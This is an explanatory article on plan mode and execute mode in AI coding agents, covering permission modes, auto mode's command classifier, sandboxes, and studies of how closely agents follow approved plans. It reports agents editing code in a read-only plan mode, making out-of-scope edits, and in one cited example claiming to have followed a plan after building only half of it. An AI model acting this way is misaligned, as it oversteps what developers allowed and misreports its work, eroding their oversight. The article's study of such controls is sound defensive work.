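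Most plans scored close to the maximum, and a measure that hardly varies can't predict much, so this result doesn't mean that a terrible plan is as good as an excellent one. The judge also couldn't check the plan against the simulated home. A plan to fetch a mug from the countertop can be clear, efficient and complete even when the mug is in a cupboard. The rating therefore measures how sensible the plan looks, not whether its assumptions are true. A developer who approves a plan without looking at the code is in a similar position.

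Evidence from coding suggests the same thing, though less directly. Zhou and colleagues measured how much of their reference plans each agent's run covered, and averaged the results over the six models.

| Tool | Where to edit | How to edit | Constraints and validation | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 79.7% | 64.5% | 41.6% | 32.8% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 49.0% | 37.1% | 28.5% |
| OpenCode | 43.8% | 31.1% | 24.8% | 33.0% |

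All three agents were better at identifying where to make a change than at stating what it must not break or how to check it. The OpenRefine plan likewise names the right part of the program but omits the limit on CSV files. OpenCode covered the least, possibly because it leaves more of its thinking unwritten, but it solved about as many tasks as Claude Code. The amount of planning visible in a run is therefore a poor guide to whether the patch will work.

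A good plan is also of limited use to an agent that can't carry out the steps. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) tested agents on obscure languages such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. The strongest agents succeeded by writing a program in a familiar language that generated the code they needed. The researchers wrote up this strategy as advice, drawing mainly on runs of Claude Opus 4.6, and gave it to three weaker agents. The advice didn't work alone, but it worked when the agents also received a small library of helper code. The weaker agents' main problem seems to have been carrying out the strategy rather than thinking of it.

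### How well models write valid plans

Several influential studies before 2025 found that language models couldn't reliably solve even simple planning problems, which was true of the models of the time but no longer holds. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new problems, including stacking blocks and delivering packages. Each problem came with a formal description of the starting situation, the goal, and what every action requires and changes. A separate program checked every plan, so plausible but invalid plans didn't count.

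The researchers also replaced all meaningful names with random strings to see how much the models relied on familiar words. The table includes Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

| Planner | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
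| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than the best conventional planner, and nearly as many when the names in the problems were meaningless. Some of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps. Conventional planners still did better on some kinds of problems, such as the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and used far less computing power. These models have since been succeeded by newer ones, so the table is more likely to understate than overstate what models can do now.

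The older tests are now much easier by comparison. PlanBench, which researchers often used to show that models couldn't plan, has block-stacking problems with at most five blocks, while Corrêa and colleagues used up to 477. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash solved unaided about 97% of the PlanBench problems tested. GPT-5.4 did much worse unaided, but solved every problem in three of the four sets with formal planning software.

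Writing a valid plan and following one are different skills. DeepSeek-R1 solved 157 of these problems, yet it had the lowest compliance of the four models Liu and colleagues tested. A formal problem also removes one of the main difficulties of planning a code change, because its description is complete and true. A coding agent has to discover the facts by reading the project, and it may miss some or get them wrong. A delivery plan that assumes the truck is in Paris can be logically valid, but it fails at the first step if the truck is in Lyon.

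## How does plan mode differ from execute mode inside a coding tool?

Plan mode gives an agent time to read the project, so it can check many of the plan's assumptions, and lets the user accept or reject the plan before any code changes. Plan mode and execute mode normally use the same model, but the model gets different instructions in each mode, and the harness carries out different tool calls.

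If the model requests an edit despite instructions not to, only the harness, the operating system or a person can stop the edit.

### The login bug in plan mode

Anthropic documents Claude Code's plan mode in enough detail to trace how it would handle the login bug. Unless another date is given, the details below come from the documentation as of late November 2026.

The user can enter plan mode by pressing Shift+Tab or typing /plan before the request. The agent can also enter it by itself. Anthropic's *Tools reference* lists a tool for entering plan mode, which needs no permission, and a tool for leaving it, which does. The agent can therefore stop editing on its own but needs approval to resume.

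When plan mode starts, the harness adds instructions to the model's context. In December 2025, the software developer Armin Ronacher examined these instructions in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* They forbid edits, commits and configuration changes, except to the plan itself, and take priority over all other instructions. They also set out four phases: understand the request, design an approach, review it against the request, and write the final plan. The harness repeats reminders that the agent is in read-only mode, but this step relies on the model to comply.

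The agent then reads auth.ts, its test file and perhaps session.ts. The harness lets it read files inside the project without the user's approval. Shell commands are harder to screen because the same tool can list a folder or delete it. If auto mode is available, a second model called the classifier normally reviews these commands, and the harness runs or blocks each one based on that review. Otherwise, the harness prompts the user before running any command that isn't on a built-in list of read-only commands.

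Plan mode limits how much the agent can learn before it writes a plan. Running the three failing tests would normally need approval from the classifier or the user, since tests can write files. Writing a new test that reproduces the bug is an edit, so it has to wait until the user approves the plan. If the existing tests don't reveal the cause, the agent may have to guess at it in the plan.

The agent can also ask the user multiple-choice questions, such as whether the fix may change session.ts. The answers give it limits it couldn't have found in the code, though at this stage the limits are only text in its context.

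Next, the agent writes the plan to a Markdown file, which Claude Code keeps in a folder in the user's home directory by default. Ronacher found that the plan needs no particular structure and that the agent appears to write it with the ordinary file-editing tool. The harness exempts the session's plan file from the ban on edits.

When the plan is ready, the agent calls the tool for leaving plan mode. In the version Ronacher examined, the call doesn't contain the plan. The harness reads the saved file and shows it to the user, who has three choices:

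- approve the plan and continue in auto mode;
- approve the plan and review each edit separately;
- keep planning, and tell the agent what to change.

The user can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it. The harness waits for the user's decision before letting the agent proceed. Anthropic warns that Shift+Tab, which normally leaves plan mode, approves the plan when pressed on the approval screen, so a user who wants to leave without approving should press Esc first.

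When the user approves the plan, the permission mode changes and the agent starts to edit. The plan remains available to it as text. Ronacher describes the agent reading the plan file and working from it. Anthropic's (2026) changelog entry of 9 November 2026, about cloud sessions in Cowork, refers to the plan as part of the result that the exit tool returns to the model. Users can also turn on an option that clears the planning conversation when they approve. That leaves less text to distract the agent from the plan, but the agent loses anything it learned while reading and didn't write down.

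When users approve a plan in this way, they accept its text and also grant the agent a set of permissions. The text may mention only auth.ts, while the permissions in auto mode cover ordinary files throughout the working directory. If the agent then edits session.ts, it has departed from the plan but stayed within its permissions. Keeping the agent to the plan requires additional checks on execution.

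### From prompt to enforced block

Ronacher found that the tools for writing files were still available in plan mode, though he had expected the tools to become read-only. Apart from the prompt, he wrote, there was "no other enforcement from what I can tell". By September 2026, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* described stronger enforcement, with Claude Code blocking edits until the user approves a plan.

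Anthropic may have added the block in the nine months between the two accounts. But a block could also have existed in December without Ronacher noticing it. The prompt and tool list show what the model receives, but a harness can offer an editing tool and still refuse the call when the model uses it. Ronacher usually ran Claude Code with all permissions granted, and mentions that plan mode had originally kept asking for approval in that setup, which suggests the harness applied some permission check early on. The published evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, but it does show that advice about plan mode should state when it was written.

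The current block doesn't apply in an interactive terminal session if the user has made bypass mode available. Bypass mode removes nearly all permission checks. The model is still instructed to plan without editing, but the harness will carry out any edit it requests. In September, the documentation applied this exception to all sessions with bypass available. By late November, it limited the exception to interactive terminal sessions, and plan mode kept its blocks in the VS Code chat panel and in automated runs.

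The exception could affect many people. Anthropic reported in August that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. It didn't report how many of those sessions also used plan mode, so the share of planning that relies on instructions alone is unknown.

Outside that exception, the block is fairly thorough. According to the documentation for developers who build programs on Claude Code, the harness first runs any custom checks the developer has added, then looks for rules that deny an action or require asking first, then applies the permission mode, and only then looks for rules that allow the action. Anthropic says that in plan mode an ordinary file edit needs a fresh decision even if an existing rule allows it, so a developer who has given standing permission for edits still sees the plan first. Agents that the main agent delegates work to also stay in plan mode.

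In these programs, "blocked" means that the harness sends the edit to the developer's approval code, which could accept it, so the strength of the limit depends on that code. Anthropic has also changed how plan mode treats shell commands. For a few versions in 2026, the harness asked the user about every command outside the read-only list, even when the classifier was available.

### Who approves an action in execute mode

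"Execute mode" is shorthand for several settings. In Claude Code, they differ mainly in who approves an action before the harness carries it out.

| Mode | Who approves | What runs without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The user, each time | Reading |
| Accept edits | The user in advance for file changes, and each time for most other commands | Reading, file edits and common file commands in the working directory |
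| Don't ask | The user in advance, through a list of allowed actions | Listed actions and those that never need approval; the harness refuses the rest |
| Auto | A classifier for most commands and network requests | Reading, edits in the working directory, and actions the classifier allows |
| Bypass permissions | Nobody, with a few exceptions | Almost everything |

Anthropic recommends Manual mode for sensitive work and accept edits mode for developers who will review the changes afterwards. Don't ask mode suits automated pipelines, where nobody is present to answer a prompt. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only inside an isolated container or virtual machine. A rule that denies a particular action applies in every mode, including bypass.

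In auto mode, a classifier reviews only some of the agent's actions. The harness first applies the user's rules, with some exceptions. It then allows reading and ordinary edits in the working directory, and sends most other actions to the classifier. By default, the classifier blocks actions such as production deployments, force pushes (which overwrite a shared project history) and sending sensitive data outside the project. When it blocks something, the agent can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, an interactive session goes back to asking the user for approval.

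Because of this order, auto mode can let through edits that aren't in the plan. Suppose the user has approved the login plan and chosen auto mode, and the agent then renames functions in another file of the same project. The edit is in the working directory, so it goes ahead without reaching the classifier, even if the user wrote "change only auth.ts" in the conversation. If the user chooses to review each edit instead, they can see the change and notice that it isn't in the plan. A rule that denies edits to that file would block the edit.

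For actions that do reach it, the classifier considers the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. Claude Code leaves the results of those calls out of its classifier requests so that hostile text in a file or web page can't directly influence the decision. If the user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks deployment until the user lifts the limit. The agent can't lift it by deciding that the condition has been met.

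However, compaction can remove such a limit, because the harness doesn't store it as a rule and the classifier finds it by rereading the conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. This works well when the plan is complete, but if the plan turns out to be wrong halfway through, the agent is probably more likely to change course without asking the user.

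### How auto mode became the starting mode

Until 2026, Claude Code asked by default before every file change and most commands. Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in the week of 23–27 March 2026, according to its release notes. It was available first on the Team plan. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a safer alternative to skipping permission checks, for developers who wanted to start a large task and walk away.

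On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. People who had already chosen a different default kept it unless they agreed to switch. By late November, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider. Organisations could turn it off, and some configurations still started in Manual. Automated runs also start in Manual. Someone who opens Claude Code without changing any settings is therefore usually in an execute mode and has to select plan mode to use it.

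Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the company's reasons for the change. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, which suggested that many were clicking without reading. To test this, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous could run.

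| | Dangerous commands blocked, out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Human testers | 143 (13.6%) |
| Auto mode's classifier | 937 (89%) |

The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. People also became less careful during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

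This is strong evidence that people review repeated prompts badly. However, the testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own projects at risk, so developers might do better on their own code. These figures also don't show how often the classifier would block a safe command.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so different kinds of work may explain part of the gap. Anthropic sells the tool and had an interest in the result, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

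According to the same article, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of individual permission requests. This may be partly because a plan is easier to judge than an isolated command and usually appears once rather than dozens of times. But a plan also contains more to disagree with, and rejecting it may just mean asking for a small change. The 39% rate therefore doesn't show that users find most of the faults in a plan.

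The evidence for auto mode also doesn't show that it keeps an agent to an approved plan, because Anthropic tested it for preventing harm. A classifier could stop every dangerous command in a session while the agent skipped two of the plan's five steps. Anthropic's training course *Plan mode* recommends approving a plan and then using auto mode when the work is routine, the specification is tight, and existing tests cover the code. Those tests can catch some departures from the plan that the classifier wasn't designed to detect.

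### What "read-only" can mean

Coding tools often describe planning as read-only, which can mean that the model is asked not to make changes, that the tools it can use are limited, or that the operating system isolates it. These differ in what happens if the model tries to change something anyway.

If plan mode's read-only limit is only an instruction to the model, nothing outside the model stops it from editing code. Cursor, an AI code editor, seems to have had this problem. In *Plan mode triggers code changes*, a thread on Cursor's support forum, a user reported that the agent kept editing code in plan mode. A Cursor representative suggested starting a new chat, because the model was more likely to lose the constraint in a long one. The representative later acknowledged that plan mode didn't reliably stay read-only and had no date for a fix. Researchers have found that models follow earlier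 instructions less reliably as sessions get longer, and this looks like the same problem, although one thread isn't enough to tell how often it happens.

A limit on tools doesn't depend on the model's memory. The harness can leave editing tools off the model's list, or keep them there and refuse the calls. Continue's *What is Plan mode?* describes the first approach. In plan mode, this open-source coding assistant removes the tools for creating, editing and deleting files, and doesn't let the agent run terminal commands. The agent can still read and search the project, compare versions and fetch web pages.

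This makes Continue's limit simpler than Claude Code's, which requires a decision on each shell command, but it also means that an agent in Continue's plan mode can't run the failing login tests before it writes the plan. Continue allows all tools that the user has connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to outside services. The read-only limit therefore covers the codebase, while what a connected service can do depends on that service.

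xAI's *Plan mode* describes the second approach in Grok Build, xAI's coding agent for the terminal. The harness rejects every edit except those to the plan file until the user approves, even if the user has chosen to approve actions automatically. Shell commands follow the ordinary permission setting. A user who wants nothing to change during planning therefore has to check that setting as well.

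Operating-system isolation works at a lower level. The harness runs commands inside a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections that any program started there can use. The operating system blocks a forbidden action when a program attempts it, so nobody has to predict what a command will do. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes this arrangement for Codex. By default, its local sandbox lets the agent write only in the current workspace and gives it no network access. OpenAI argues that a sandbox lets users trust enforced limits and not just the agent's intentions.

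Codex also shows that plan mode and a read-only sandbox can be separate settings. OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* describes one command that asks the agent to propose a plan before implementation and another that sets what it can do without asking. OpenAI advises anyone who wants to plan without making changes to choose read-only permissions. The *Codex Manual* further divides permissions into an approval mode, which determines when Codex asks for approval, and a sandbox mode, which determines what it can access.

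A strict read-only sandbox isn't always the most useful setting for planning, because a test suite that writes temporary files may fail there for reasons unrelated to the bug. A looser setting can give the agent better evidence for its plan, but it also increases the chance that the agent will change something. The stricter setting seems the better starting point for an unfamiliar project or one with valuable data.

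### How other tools handle planning and approval

Most of these tools follow the same sequence as Claude Code, in which the agent reads, asks questions, writes a plan and waits. JetBrains' *Plan Mode* describes this sequence for Junie, the company's coding agent, and Cursor's *Plan Mode* describes it for Cursor. Google's terminal agent, Gemini CLI, has a dedicated tool for asking the user questions, which Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* presents as a way to avoid guessing what the user wants. The table shows where the tools differ.

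| Tool | What imposes the limit | What can run during planning | Where the plan is | What happens on approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The harness, except in some sessions with bypass available | Reading, plus shell commands that the classifier or user approves | Markdown file, by default in the home directory | The user picks an execute mode and the agent starts editing |
| Codex | Instructions for planning; a sandbox for the separate permission setting | Depends on the permission setting | Session history | Codex switches to its Default mode and implements the plan |
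| Continue | The harness, by removing tools | Reading, searching, web pages and all MCP tools, but no terminal commands | The conversation | The user switches to Agent mode |
| Cursor | Apparently instructions, at least in part | Reading, searching and questions | Home directory, or the workspace if the user saves it there | The user clicks Build, and Cursor switches to Agent mode |
| Gemini CLI | The harness, through its policy rules | Read-only tools and questions | Markdown file in a plans directory | The agent moves to a mode that allows edits |
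| Grok Build | The harness for edits; the permission setting for shell commands | Reading, plus shell commands and MCP tools that the permission setting allows | Plan file for the session | The agent starts building |
| Junie | Not specified in the documentation | Read-only operations | Markdown file | The user confirms, and Junie implements the plan |

Where a plan is saved affects who can use it later. A file in the home directory is convenient for one developer, but colleagues won't see it unless someone shares it. Cursor lets the user save the plan to the workspace for that reason. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a coding agent that saves its plans in the workspace automatically. Codex keeps the proposed plan in the session's history. Cunningham's *Plan mode*, which describes the change that introduced this, explains that the plan reappears when the user resumes the session.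 A plan stored outside the model's context can also still be compared with the work after compaction.

The contents of a plan also vary by tool. Snowflake's agent lists what it found in the code, an ordered set of steps, a way to verify the result and the most important files. Junie typically divides a plan into requirements, technical design, testing and delivery steps. In the OpenRefine example, a requirements section would have given the agent an obvious place to state that CSV imports must stay the same. The agent would still have had to discover that requirement, but if it had not, a reviewer might have noticed that the section listed no limits.

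Approving a plan can take longer than a single click. Junie lets the user save the plan and end the session without implementing it, so another person could review the file first. It also updates the plan if the requirements change during planning. In Codex, the user can choose how much reasoning the model should use before implementation starts, so it can use more reasoning for the plan than for the edits, or less.

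Some users would prefer less separation between planning and execution. In a feature request on Cursor's forum titled *Plan mode*, a user asked for Build to carry out the plan without switching to Agent mode, so that the whole job would remain one session organised around the plan. This would preserve what the agent learned during planning. The thread also raises the opposite idea, a button that starts building in a new chat with a fresh context, which would remove the clutter from planning.

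Aider, an open-source coding tool, introduced an early form of this division in 2024. In its architect mode, one model works out how to solve the problem, and a second model, the editor, turns that proposal into changes to specific files. The purpose was to use a model that reasons well without also relying on it for the mechanical work of editing. Plan mode, by contrast, usually keeps the same model and changes what it is allowed to do.

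## What can keep execution tied to the plan?

When a user approves a plan, most coding tools let the agent edit files across the project, whether or not the plan mentions them. Suppose a developer approves three steps for the login bug:

1. Run the failing tests.
2. Correct the expiry check in auth.ts.
3. Run the full test suite.

The agent does all three steps, but after the second it also renames a function in format.ts. Claude Code's auto mode would allow this edit, because the harness has no list of planned edits to compare it with.

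In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) followed plans from approval to finished code. Sixteen developers each planned two new features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager. They planned one in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, and the other in Waypoint, a review tool the researchers built. Agents then implemented all 32 accepted plans unsupervised. In the plans from ordinary plan mode, the researchers could trace 18 commitments that developers had added during review, such as a required test or a design choice, and the agents carried out 11 of them.

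One of the seven failures resembles the format.ts edit on a larger scale. The developer didn't want the agent to change 83 places in the code one by one, so the accepted plan included a shared module for reading the data. The agent created the module, connected one place to it, and edited the others separately across 34 files.

### Reminders and rule files

The mildest remedy is to repeat the plan to the agent as it works. Liu and colleagues put the standard four-phase plan back into the agent's context every five steps. The table shows average plan compliance, first for runs that fixed the bug and then for runs that didn't.

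| Model | Plan given once | Plan repeated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.75 / 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83 / 0.81 | 0.85 / 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.71 / 0.42 |
| Devstral-small | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.92 / 0.91 |

Only DeepSeek-V3 improved noticeably. Liu and colleagues describe the other three models as similar to before, which fits GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small but not DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's unsuccessful runs covered about one of the four phases on average, similar to the runs that malformed tool calls cut short under other versions of the plan.

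The researchers nevertheless report that reminders raised every model's success rate. GPT-5 mini's compliance scores barely moved, so covering more of the plan can't explain its improvement. The researchers suggest that reminders keep agents from getting sidetracked, for example by exploring unrelated directories. The compliance score wouldn't reflect this, because reading an irrelevant file still counts as navigation. But when Fan and colleagues' harness repeated the current plan on every turn, only the smallest of four models clearly benefited.

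A reminder can also leave out what is already done. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that gives the agent its plan as a worklist that shrinks as results come in, leaving only the remaining steps and their conditions. An agent that has lost its place could find it from this list, whereas the full four-phase plan looks the same at step 5 and step 50.

Rule files and memory files also work by adding text. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, examined two popular sets for the coding tools Cursor and Cline. One has the agent plan, code, test, debug and reflect in a cycle. The other stores the project's conventions, specification and progress for later sessions. DAPLab objects that these files "just add text" and that the agent can disregard them. In one example, the agent says it will build both halves of an application, builds only one, and reports that it followed the plan.

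DAPLab's main remedy for skipped steps is a separate plan file. The agent must review, test and check off each step before starting the next. To keep the agent from ignoring conventions, DAPLab has it find the rules relevant to a request and puts them at the top of the prompt. DAPLab calls this enforcement, but a model can still disregard rules at the top of a prompt. The agent can also check off a step it hasn't done, unless the harness inspects the plan file. DAPLab bases its argument on experience with Cline and reports no measurements.

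A written scope limit can greatly reduce out-of-scope actions even when nothing enforces it. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a pilot by Qu and colleagues, who gave Claude Code, running the GLM-4.6 model, 76 harmless tasks in two versions. When the prompt ended with a statement of what was authorised and what was out of scope, the agent never went beyond the request. When the researchers removed only that statement, it did so in 17.1% of runs. Writing "change only auth.ts" in a plan therefore probably helps, at least while the sentence stays in the context. But a result of zero in 76 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, which would matter for an agent that runs hundreds of tasks a week.

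### To-do lists, checkpoints and tests

Checks between steps can reveal a departure from the plan before the agent builds more work on it, though they don't prevent one. Each kind of check detects something different.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| To-do list | A step the agent left open | A step marked as done without the work; an edit that isn't on the list |
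| Checkpoint, a saved copy of the files to compare with later | Every file that has changed since | A skipped step that needed no edit, such as running a test |
| Test | A fault in behaviour that the test covers | Missing work that it doesn't cover; an unplanned edit that breaks nothing |

In the login example, only the checkpoint would reveal the edit to format.ts, and it would also let the developer undo it. A person or program still has to decide whether the edit was part of the plan, which is easier if the plan lists the files to be changed. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that a plan also state what must stay true, which commands will check the result, where to roll back to, and which operations are risky. In the OpenRefine case, the plan would state that CSV imports must stay unchanged and include a test to check this.

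*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) automates part of the comparison. The agent records which files and tests belong to each requirement, and a warning appears when a changed file isn't linked to any requirement. The check depends on the agent's own records, so a missing or false link can undermine it.

In Felder and colleagues' study, tests did not reliably show whether agents had followed the plan. All 32 planned implementations passed every test of the requested features, and so did 16 more that agents wrote without a plan. But in one of the 32, the agent stopped after the server-side work and left out the planned web and mobile changes. The tests did not detect this because they covered the database and the server's interface to other programs, not what users see.

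Waypoint requires more than a passing test. Each phase of its plans ends with a list of criteria. If a command can check a criterion, the plan includes the command and its expected result, and the agent must attach the output as evidence. A person checks the other criteria, such as whether a page looks right. Under this workflow, agents carried out 31 of the 33 commitments that developers had added, compared with 11 of 18 under ordinary plan mode.

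Six of the seven commitments that agents missed under ordinary plan mode were planned tests, final checks or a promise to deliver the work in small increments. Criteria that require evidence directly target such omissions. But Waypoint also changed the plan's format and the instructions for carrying it out, and developers asked for different things when they used it. Felder and colleagues therefore present the counts as a description, not as a test of any one feature. Implementations with Waypoint also took longer, averaging 21.7 minutes instead of 15.0, and cost $4.15 each instead of $3.29.

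Most of Waypoint's workflow is instructions to the agent. A harness can go further and block the next step until a check passes. *OSFoundry* (2026), a system for building operating systems with agents, does this in a loop. If the code doesn't match the specification or meet the plan's success criteria, the agent gets the failure as feedback and tries again. The work goes to review only when everything passes.

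### Executors that run the plan

In all these arrangements, the agent still reads the plan and chooses its own next action. An executor takes over part of that choice. It is software that reads the plan's structure and decides which step the model works on next. Oota and colleagues built one for each of their four planning modes:

- The predefined executor gives the model the steps of a fixed list in order. The model can work out how to do the current step, but nothing it finds changes the later ones.
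- The sequential executor runs one step, shows the result to a replanner, and lets it revise the remaining steps.
- The hierarchical executor has an orchestrator, which splits the task into subgoals, hands them to separate workers and combines what they return.
- The search executor writes up to four competing plans and tries each one from a fresh start. A judge model then picks the best attempt, without seeing whether any of them passed the benchmark's own test.

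The researchers ran every executor on every task, regardless of which mode the model would have chosen. They also ran a version in which the model chose the mode. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, with the two arrangements without an executor at the top.

| Arrangement | ALFWorld: DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 | SWE-bench: DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
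| No plan | 44.0 | 53.5 | 11.2 | 38.4 | 17.9 | 12.7 |
| Plan as text | 48.0 | 54.0 | 15.3 | 36.0 | 22.3 | 12.6 |
| Predefined | 55.6 | 55.0 | 51.5 | 37.2 | 30.3 | 24.7 |
| Sequential | 63.3 | 66.2 | 55.0 | 39.5 | 23.9 | 17.0 |
| Hierarchical | 84.0 | 71.4 | 60.0 | 44.2 | 33.0 | 29.0 |
| Search | 91.8 | 79.6 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 29.6 | 21.1 |
| Mode chosen by the model | 72.1 | 66.7 | 56.0 | 41.5 | 31.3 | 25.7 |

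Oota and colleagues found that, compared with supplying the plan as text, the best of the four executors raised DeepSeek-V4's success from 48.0% to 91.8% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and from 36.0% to 44.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The best executor was search for the household tasks and hierarchical for bug fixes. The researchers identified it from results on the same tasks, so a developer who had to choose in advance might do worse. When the model picked the execution mode, success rose only to 72.1% and 41.5%. On bug fixes, the text plan had slightly lowered DeepSeek-V4's success, so the best executor's gain was 8.2 points over the text plan but 5.8 points over no plan.

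An executor controls which step comes next, but it can't guarantee that the model completes the step or does nothing else. The hierarchical executor was the best of the four on SWE-bench for all three models. But in one measured run each, DeepSeek-V4 finished only 16% of its planned units and Qwen3.6 only 27%. DeepSeek-V4 planned 13.7 units per issue and completed two. The executor's advantage at fixing bugs therefore didn't come from the agent carrying out the whole plan. A worker assigned the fix in auth.ts could still rename a function in format.ts.

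### Extra attempts and the choice of mode

Search averages 3.35 attempts per task, so part of its advantage could come from the extra attempts. To check this, Oota and colleagues ran the plain loop without a plan three times per task and had the same judge pick one attempt. They also counted how often at least one of the three succeeded, which is the success rate a perfect judge would have achieved.

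| Benchmark and model | Plain loop, one attempt | Three attempts, judge picks | Three attempts, any success | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 | 44.0 | 52.6 | 60.0 | 91.8 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6 | 53.5 | 66.4 | 75.8 | 79.6 |
| WebArena, DeepSeek-V4 | 45.5 | 45.2 | 59.4 | 58.0 |
| WebArena, Qwen3.6 | 33.2 | 38.6 | 54.8 | 57.7 |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 | 38.4 | 41.0 | 51.3 | 40.0 |
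| SWE-bench, Qwen3.6 | 17.9 | 30.4 | 38.1 | 29.6 |

On the household tasks, extra attempts explain only part of the gain from search. Search beat three plain attempts even when the best attempt was always chosen, and the margin was wide for DeepSeek-V4. Trying different plans seems to help when the agent doesn't know where to find an object, such as a mug. On the bug fixes, three plain attempts with a judge did slightly better than search.

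The hierarchical executor's lead on bug fixes also shrinks in this comparison. It solved 44.2% of the issues with DeepSeek-V4 and 33.0% with Qwen3.6, in each case about three points more than the three judged attempts, which is close to the variation between repeated runs. The hierarchical executor doesn't restart the task, but it generally uses more text and more model calls than the plain loop, and this comparison doesn't match the two methods for compute. For coding, it is still unclear whether turning a plan into control flow works better than using a similar amount of compute on plain attempts.

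An agent could gain by choosing a mode for each task if different modes suit different tasks, but on SWE-bench with DeepSeek-V4, most of the apparent gain came from having more tries. A perfect chooser, which always picked a mode that worked if there was one, would have solved 55.2% of the issues. That figure counts an issue as solved if any of four separate runs succeeded. Running the hierarchical executor three times and counting any success gave 53.8%.

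The models showed no reliable skill at choosing a mode to suit the task. Oota and colleagues shuffled each model's choices among the tasks, so that each mode was used as often as before but without regard to the task. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 solved 41.5% of issues with its real choices and would have solved 40.6% with shuffled ones. On ALFWorld, its real choices did worse than shuffled ones, at 72.1% compared with 74.5%. Real choices did not do significantly better than shuffled ones in any of the ten combinations of model and benchmark tested. Letting the model think longer before choosing did not consistently improve results. Showing it examples of tasks and the modes that had solved them often raised success, by up to 16 percentage points on ALFWorld but by less than three on SWE-bench.

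In 11 of the study's 12 combinations, using the best single mode throughout solved more tasks than letting the model choose. A team that wants to use an executor would therefore do better to compare the modes on its own past work and pick one than to have the model choose each time.

### When strictness does harm

An executor that keeps the agent to its plan does so even when the plan is wrong. In the OpenRefine example, it would make the agent turn off trimming for CSV files as well as TSV files, because that was in the plan. If the login bug turned out to be in session.ts, a rigid executor would still have the agent edit auth.ts after reading the code, even though that edit couldn't fix the bug.

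The predefined executor, which never revises its list, did worse than the sequential one on the household tasks for all three models, by between 3.5 and 11.2 points. An agent often has to look in several places for an object, so a list written beforehand is easily wrong. On bug fixes, the predefined executor did slightly worse for DeepSeek-V4 but six to eight points better for Qwen3.6 and Gemma-4. However, on coding tasks it enforced only the order of the steps and left the agent free to depart from their content, so these results don't show that rigid plans are safe for code.

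*Soteria* offers a strict mode for work where any departure from the plan would be unacceptable. In this mode, the agent can make only the moves in the plan whose conditions are met. Even without it, a monitor checks every tool call against the tool's requirements and the user's policies before the call runs. Strict mode makes sense when someone has already verified the plan against those policies. A plan for an ordinary bug fix is rarely complete enough, since the agent may discover the cause only after it starts work.

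### Limits on what the agent may edit

A harness can restrict which files an agent may change while leaving the order of work to the agent. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, each agent that writes code receives a single task and a list of the files it may change. *OSFoundry* similarly limits changes to the plan's scope, down to particular modules and functions. If the harness enforced a file list for the login plan, it would reject the edit to format.ts.

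Whether a developer can set this up depends on the tool. According to *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Claude Code can run a custom check before every write and shell command, while several other tools, including Windsurf and Kiro, do little or nothing at run time to enforce the permissions in an agent's definition file. A check on the editing tool alone misses file changes made through shell commands.

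*Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) describes a system for several agents working on the same code at once. It closes this gap by having a trusted program make all the writes to files. Before starting, each agent lists the files it will change and the files it might need to change. The system allows writes to files on the first list and blocks writes to files on neither list. The first write to a file on the second list triggers a new check for conflicts with the other agents.

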